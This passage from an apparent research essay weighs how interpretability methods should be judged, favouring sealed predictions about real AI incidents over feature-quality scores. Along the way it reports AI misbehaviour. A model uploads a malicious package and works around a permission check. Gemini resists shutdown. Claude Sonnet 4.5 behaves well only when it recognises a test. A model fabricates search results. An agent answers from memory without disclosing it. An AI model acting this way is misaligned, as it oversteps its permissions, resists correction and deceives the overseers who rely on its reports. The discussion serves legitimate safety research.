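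Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did something close to this with ordinary chatbot behaviour. They looked for odd replies that nobody had planted, then measured how edits to the prompt changed those replies. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 tries. When the researchers renamed two values in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30.

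An AI predictor then had to judge whether each edit would change the behaviour substantially. It saw the transcript, either alone or with one of three tools that read activations. The researchers measured how often it rated an edit that mattered above one that didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 with the transcript alone, 0.812 with a sparse autoencoder, 0.810 with an activation oracle and 0.808 with an NLA. Two other predictors didn't benefit from the tools either, and the NLA lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.793 to 0.654.

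The tools' descriptions usually included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but not the causal link between them. The NLA's descriptions included the link in only three of the 479 cases where there was one. In one case, Gemma had to look up what goals people set on a streaming site, and it chose a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, which led the predictor to conclude wrongly that changing the default wouldn't affect the choice. The predictor had been right when it was given only the transcript.

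This result is stronger evidence than the AuditBench scores against using such tools to explain a single reply, because the behaviours arose naturally. It doesn't settle whether the tools can explain incidents. The prompts were short compared with an agent's transcript, and Karvonen and colleagues kept only cases where a clear edit had a clear effect. They also barred the predictor from using steering or activation patching, since changing the activations would come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

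### What the score leaves out

Karvonen and colleagues note that their explanations are about behaviour, not the model's internal computation. The illustrative score has the same limit. Suppose one team thinks the agent had doubts about the simulation and ignored them, and another thinks it had no doubts. Both would predict that more evidence makes no difference, so both could score 0.002, although only one is right about what happened inside the model.

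Referees could partly fix this by sealing experiments on the activations too. A team that claims to have found the internal state behind the attack would name a direction in the activations, then predict the rate of uploads after the referees remove it and after they instead remove a random direction of the same size. If the team correctly predicted rates of 0.10 and 0.45, that would support the claimed mechanism in a way that no edit to the text could. The agent would also have to do its legitimate work as well as it did before the removal.

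Even then, the predictions would be about replays, so the team would still have to show that the same state was present just before the original upload.

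## Explaining incidents compared with finding features as a measure of success

Few interpretability papers make a prediction about an incident and let somebody else check it. Most report how well a method finds features, which researchers can measure on any model they can download, without waiting for an incident. Many researchers have lost confidence in those measurements. Explaining incidents is one possible replacement, but it has problems too.

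### How researchers score features

A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation x as a sum of feature directions:

x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each z is how active that feature is. The list of features is often 32 or more times as long as the activation, but nearly all the z values are zero for any given token.

Researchers measure reconstruction error by comparing x̂ with the original x. They often report it as explained variance:

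explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of x̂) ÷ (average squared distance of x from its mean)

A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. Sparsity is the number of features active at once. An SAE allowed to use more features at once copies the activation better but gives the investigator a longer list to read, so researchers usually compare errors at the same sparsity.

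These two numbers don't show whether the features mean anything. Researchers therefore have an AI model write a label for each feature, then score how well the label predicts which texts activate the feature. They also steer with features to see whether the intended behaviour changes while other behaviours stay the same. Finally, they try the features on a downstream task, one that someone might want done for its own sake, such as spotting harmful requests.

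### Why confidence in these scores fell

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had performed worse on that task than a linear probe, a much simpler method. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples.

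The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of jailbreak left out of its training. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even its training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on requests similar to those examples but distinctly worse on the new kinds of jailbreak. This surprised Smith and colleagues, who had expected a few meaningful features to leave less room for accidental patterns. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

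They also trained a linear probe on x̂ instead of x, and it did significantly worse on the new requests. The SAE had apparently lost some of the information about harmful intent. An investigator who reads only the features could miss the cause of an incident for the same reason, even when the explained variance is high.

The SAE did help the researchers clean their data by revealing that the harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A detector could have learned these differences instead of harm. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found similar data problems about as well with simple methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong method to compare against.

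Smith and colleagues also point out a flaw in label scores. The usual score is an average over all features, so a few unreadable features barely lower it, even if they are active all the time. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features with clear labels and ten meaningless ones that are active on every token. Its average score would be excellent, but if 20 features are active on each token, half of the features the investigator reads would be meaningless.

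Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the scores on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 features, some much more common than others, and combined about 20 at a time to make each activation. Four SAE designs each reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. This is a problem for explaining incidents, because an unusual action may well depend on a rare feature.

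They then trained SAEs on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with versions that had to keep some of their random starting values.

| Score | Fully trained SAE | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label quality | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If a partly random dictionary scores almost as well as a trained one, a good score is poor evidence that the features are the ones the model uses. This doesn't show that trained SAEs learn nothing, because one of the partly random versions also had room to learn. Its directions could move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started, and such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with something at right angles to its starting point.

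### The pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAEs a lower priority after its 2025 results, and by December it had changed its whole approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team writes that it spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction and sparsity without learning much about whether SAEs were useful. It now wants researchers to try the simplest methods first and to give each project a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards a safety goal.

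Its main example is a pre-release test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's usual tests had found no misalignment, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, it misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Reading activations was essential, but SAEs did no better than simple steering.

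In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) also gave up the goal of completely understanding a model. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reported that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

The standard has spread since then. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging interpretability by the decisions it leads to outside the field. They note that prompting and fine-tuning often control a model better than interpretability methods do. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, reviewers flagged 21.8% of submissions as not actionable enough.

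Newer tools such as NLAs have helped with planted flaws but not with natural behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because a planted flaw often shows up in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever doesn't belong, whereas a natural mistake is usually caused by something already visible in the prompt.

Some researchers think the pragmatic turn went too far. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that when interpretability has to beat black-box methods that use fewer resources, researchers keep the work that improves the score rather than the work that produces understanding. This is a fair complaint about some tasks. For example, a linear probe can detect harmful requests almost perfectly without showing why a model agrees to one. But that is a reason to choose tasks that can't be done well without an explanation,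 and explaining incidents might provide such tasks.

### Four premises, tested

The case for judging interpretability by incidents rests on four premises:

1. The people who built the method didn't choose what it has to explain.
2. Somebody needs the answer to make a decision.
3. Simpler methods can compete on equal terms.
4. A wrong explanation can be exposed.

Researchers who pick their own examples can keep the ones that work, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged doing with their published graphs. Incidents happen whether or not they suit a tool, but companies still choose which ones to study with white-box methods and which results to publish, so selection may just happen later. A company could avoid this by committing in advance to attempt a white-box explanation of every incident above a certain severity and to report the failures.

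Some explanations clearly affect decisions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 received search results containing fake defamatory content about Anthropic and made up different results. This looked like deception, but closer inspection showed that the model had taken the content for a prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model), which it had been trained to ignore. A developer who thought the model was protecting Anthropic's reputation would have tried to fix the wrong problem.

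But the answers that require reading activations may matter least to decisions. Nobody knows whether Mythos 5 believed its claim that the internet was simulated. Anthropic could still improve its monitor by hiding the chain of thought from it, which works whether or not the model was sincere. Orgad and colleagues count only decisions that people would not have made without the finding. By that test, Anthropic's activation readings have shown little success so far, though they could matter later if a company has to decide whether to trust what its models write.

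White-box methods and simpler methods rarely compete on equal terms. To find out why Gemini resisted shutdown, Google DeepMind's team read its reasoning and changed the prompt, then stopped investigating because that had answered the question. Stopping was sensible, but it means that white-box methods are mostly used on the cases that simpler methods couldn't solve. When investigators use both, they normally read the transcript before they look at the activations, so they can't tell how much the activations added. In a summary of their study, Karvonen and colleagues say that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript.

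The last premise holds best for claims about behaviour. Anthropic's replays overturned its first account of Mythos 5 within weeks. Claims about what a model believed are harder to refute, but they usually imply something testable. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a system card's claim that a model considered its workaround for a permission check legitimate. This claim reassures readers only because it suggests that the model would have stopped if it had considered the workaround illegitimate. An investigator should state that prediction and try to test it, and until then the claim is only suggestive.

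Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that several different features can each seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which one did. So even a successful experiment on the activations may be consistent with more than one explanation.

### Too few cases, and too well known

Only a handful of incidents are well documented, and they are far from typical. Many of the best-documented ones come from hacking tests. A method could fail to explain any of them and still explain most everyday mistakes.

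Researchers can respond by practising on ordinary mistakes and saving the notorious ones for a final test. Karvonen and colleagues searched 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations, for odd behaviour and had an AI agent investigate it. Each investigation cost about $1.90, not counting running the model under study. Their cases are somewhat too easy because the behaviour had to occur in at least 30% of runs, which would have excluded the sofa insult, at 2%.

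Hindsight is a more serious problem, since almost anyone can think of a plausible cause once they know what happened. Karvonen and colleagues checked this using four published cases in which an NLA had suggested why a model misbehaved or how it worked. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The researchers described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for their best guesses. In every case, the right answer was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have helped the models a little.

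If good guesses are this easy to make, coming up with the right explanation deserves little credit unless researchers also show that it is right and the other guesses are wrong. Sealed predictions matter because they can help show this.

Public explanations cause a related problem, because an AI may recall them instead of working them out. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an AI agent to work out what the parts of small language models do, and it seemed to do well when they compared its answers with published ones. But when they asked the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, about one of the tasks, it listed the published parts and their functions from memory. The agent hadn't mentioned this while it was working, and its answers had mostly avoided the original paper's terms.

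Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent was using its experiments by mixing the results with scrambled versions. Accuracy hardly changed until the mix was more than 70% noise, then fell sharply. So the agent needed the evidence, though memory may have helped it cope with the noise. The same check would work for an AI agent that investigates a famous incident. A safer approach is to use an investigator whose training ended before the incident became public, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their guessing test. That gets harder over time, because researchers will want to use the newest models as investigators.

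### What a failure would show

A white-box team may study an incident and find nothing because the cause was a line in the prompt, as with Grok, or a bug in the server. Such a failure is not evidence against interpretability.

Incidents with causes outside the model are less suitable tests of interpretability, but a good method should be able to report that the model's computation was normal. Such a report could have saved engineers some searching for the 2025 bug that sometimes dropped Claude's most probable token. When a line in the prompt triggered the incident, interpretability can still explain why the model reacted so badly to it. A team must not declare a case unsuitable only after failing to explain it, so referees should rule out server faults before the team starts.

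An explanation of one incident may also be useless for predicting the next. Anthropic could learn exactly why Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package and still be surprised by the next model's behaviour in a hospital's billing system. The best reply is that a good explanation should at least predict similar cases, as when Lindsey and colleagues' account of the "bomb" jailbreak led them to try forbidding punctuation. Beyond similar cases, the objection seems right. Lee and colleagues want interpretability to find a model's weak points before release and turn them into test questions. Explaining past incidents, however many, would not show that interpretability can do this.

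Another objection is that this test requires results too early. Researchers may need a reliable list of features before they can explain incidents, much as doctors needed anatomy. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work is valuable, and cite early studies of where models store facts, which other researchers later used to edit those facts.

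Researchers don't all have to work on incidents for the field to be tested on explaining them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic follows its curiosity while investigating a question and uses objective tasks mainly to check the result at the end. Explaining incidents could serve as the same kind of check. If feature research is laying the groundwork, teams that study model internals should eventually explain incidents better than teams that only read transcripts, and funders can reasonably ask when.

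### Could there be no short explanation?

Some critics think mechanistic interpretability is hopeless. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a large model's abilities depend on terabytes of weights, so no faithful account of them could fit in a paragraph. If one could, developers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same job. The essay quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago. A summary also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

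The essay also lists disappointing results. For example, researchers used "saliency maps" to highlight the parts of an image that a model relied on, but a 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when parts of the model were replaced with random numbers. Another team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in one task, but those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

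Defenders can answer that explaining an incident only requires identifying what made the difference between two outcomes, and that explanation can be short however large the model is. Karvonen and colleagues nearly eliminated Gemma's mistake about a piece of code by changing two names. Sharkey and colleagues also mention a small model that learned to add numbers on a clock face using a kind of wave arithmetic. Nobody had expected this method, but researchers could understand it once they found it.

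This answer works only where some difference stands out. Karvonen and colleagues found many behaviours where none did. For example, a trivial edit might change the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna for no reason that anyone could state. They discarded such cases, and report finding fewer behaviours with a concrete cause in more capable models. After they filtered out vague causes and balanced the numbers of true and false claims, 46% of the claims about an 8-billion-parameter model remained, compared with 33% for a 397-billion-parameter model. This trend is what sceptics would predict, though it is based on only three models of different sizes.

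*If we had a misalignment warning shot* also raises the possibility that one part of a model might cause an action while another represents it as wrong, in which case there would be no single answer to whether the model knew what it was doing.

The sceptics' argument is strongest against seeking a complete account of a model, which Google DeepMind's team has also stopped pursuing, and weaker against explaining incidents. AI Frontiers favours studying broad patterns across many neurons, and a researcher could use such a pattern to test whether Mythos 5 ignored signs that the internet was real. Researchers can find out whether notorious actions are more like the code mistake or more like Sarah and Anna only by trying to explain a fair sample of them.

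### Prediction, detection, control and repair

Explaining incidents is one of several measures of success that go beyond finding features. Each measures something useful, and a method can do well on one without doing well on the others.

Prediction is the easiest measure to score, but accurate predictions may not reflect any knowledge of the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on thousands of experiments on its own behaviour. It learned to predict the effect of new edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model. But a different small model did just as well when they trained it on the same experiments. Qwen had apparently learned patterns in the data that other models could also learn, without using information about its own internals.

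Detection has the most practical successes, including the linear probe for harmful requests, but it can mislead when two concepts always appear together. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training text mentions only male doctors, and a neuron that is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word. The neuron might represent "doctor", which would make the translation biased, or "male", which would not. To find out which, someone has to test the neuron on sentences that contain only one of the two concepts.

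Control means changing what a model does, for example by steering. Developers often want control, but features can stop working in new settings. Lee and colleagues cite a "refusal" feature that researchers found in chats but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

Repair is the measure of success closest to what the public wants after an incident. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps an expert catch a mistake and whether the resulting fix works. In one of Barez's examples, a patient with a cough and shortness of breath has just taken a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The imagined auditing system reports that the model paid too little attention to jet lag, and adjusts the model. But a long flight also makes a blood clot in the lungs more likely, and a doctor should worry about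 that first, so the repair could work as planned and still leave the model more dangerous.

A repair can also work without anyone having found the cause, as when OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery by editing the system prompt.

| Standard | What it rewards | What it misses | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction and sparsity | Short, accurate copies of activations | Rare features, and whether the model uses any of them | Copy the common features well and ignore the rest |
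| Readable labels | Features that people can name | Features that are always active but mean nothing | Add thousands of rare features that are easy to name |
| Detection | Spotting a known kind of trouble | Why it happened, and kinds that nobody has labelled | Learn quirks of the test data, such as brackets |
| Control, including steering | Changing behaviour on demand | What caused the behaviour originally | Compare with a badly written prompt, or don't report side effects |
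| Prediction | Knowing which changes matter | What happens inside, if rival accounts predict the same results | Choose edits with obvious effects |
| Repair | Fixes that work | The cause, and harm outside the tested cases | Suppress the behaviour only in the cases that get tested |
| Incident explanation | An account of a real action that beats simpler accounts | Everyday failures and future ones | Publish only the successes, or make the predictions after seeing the results |
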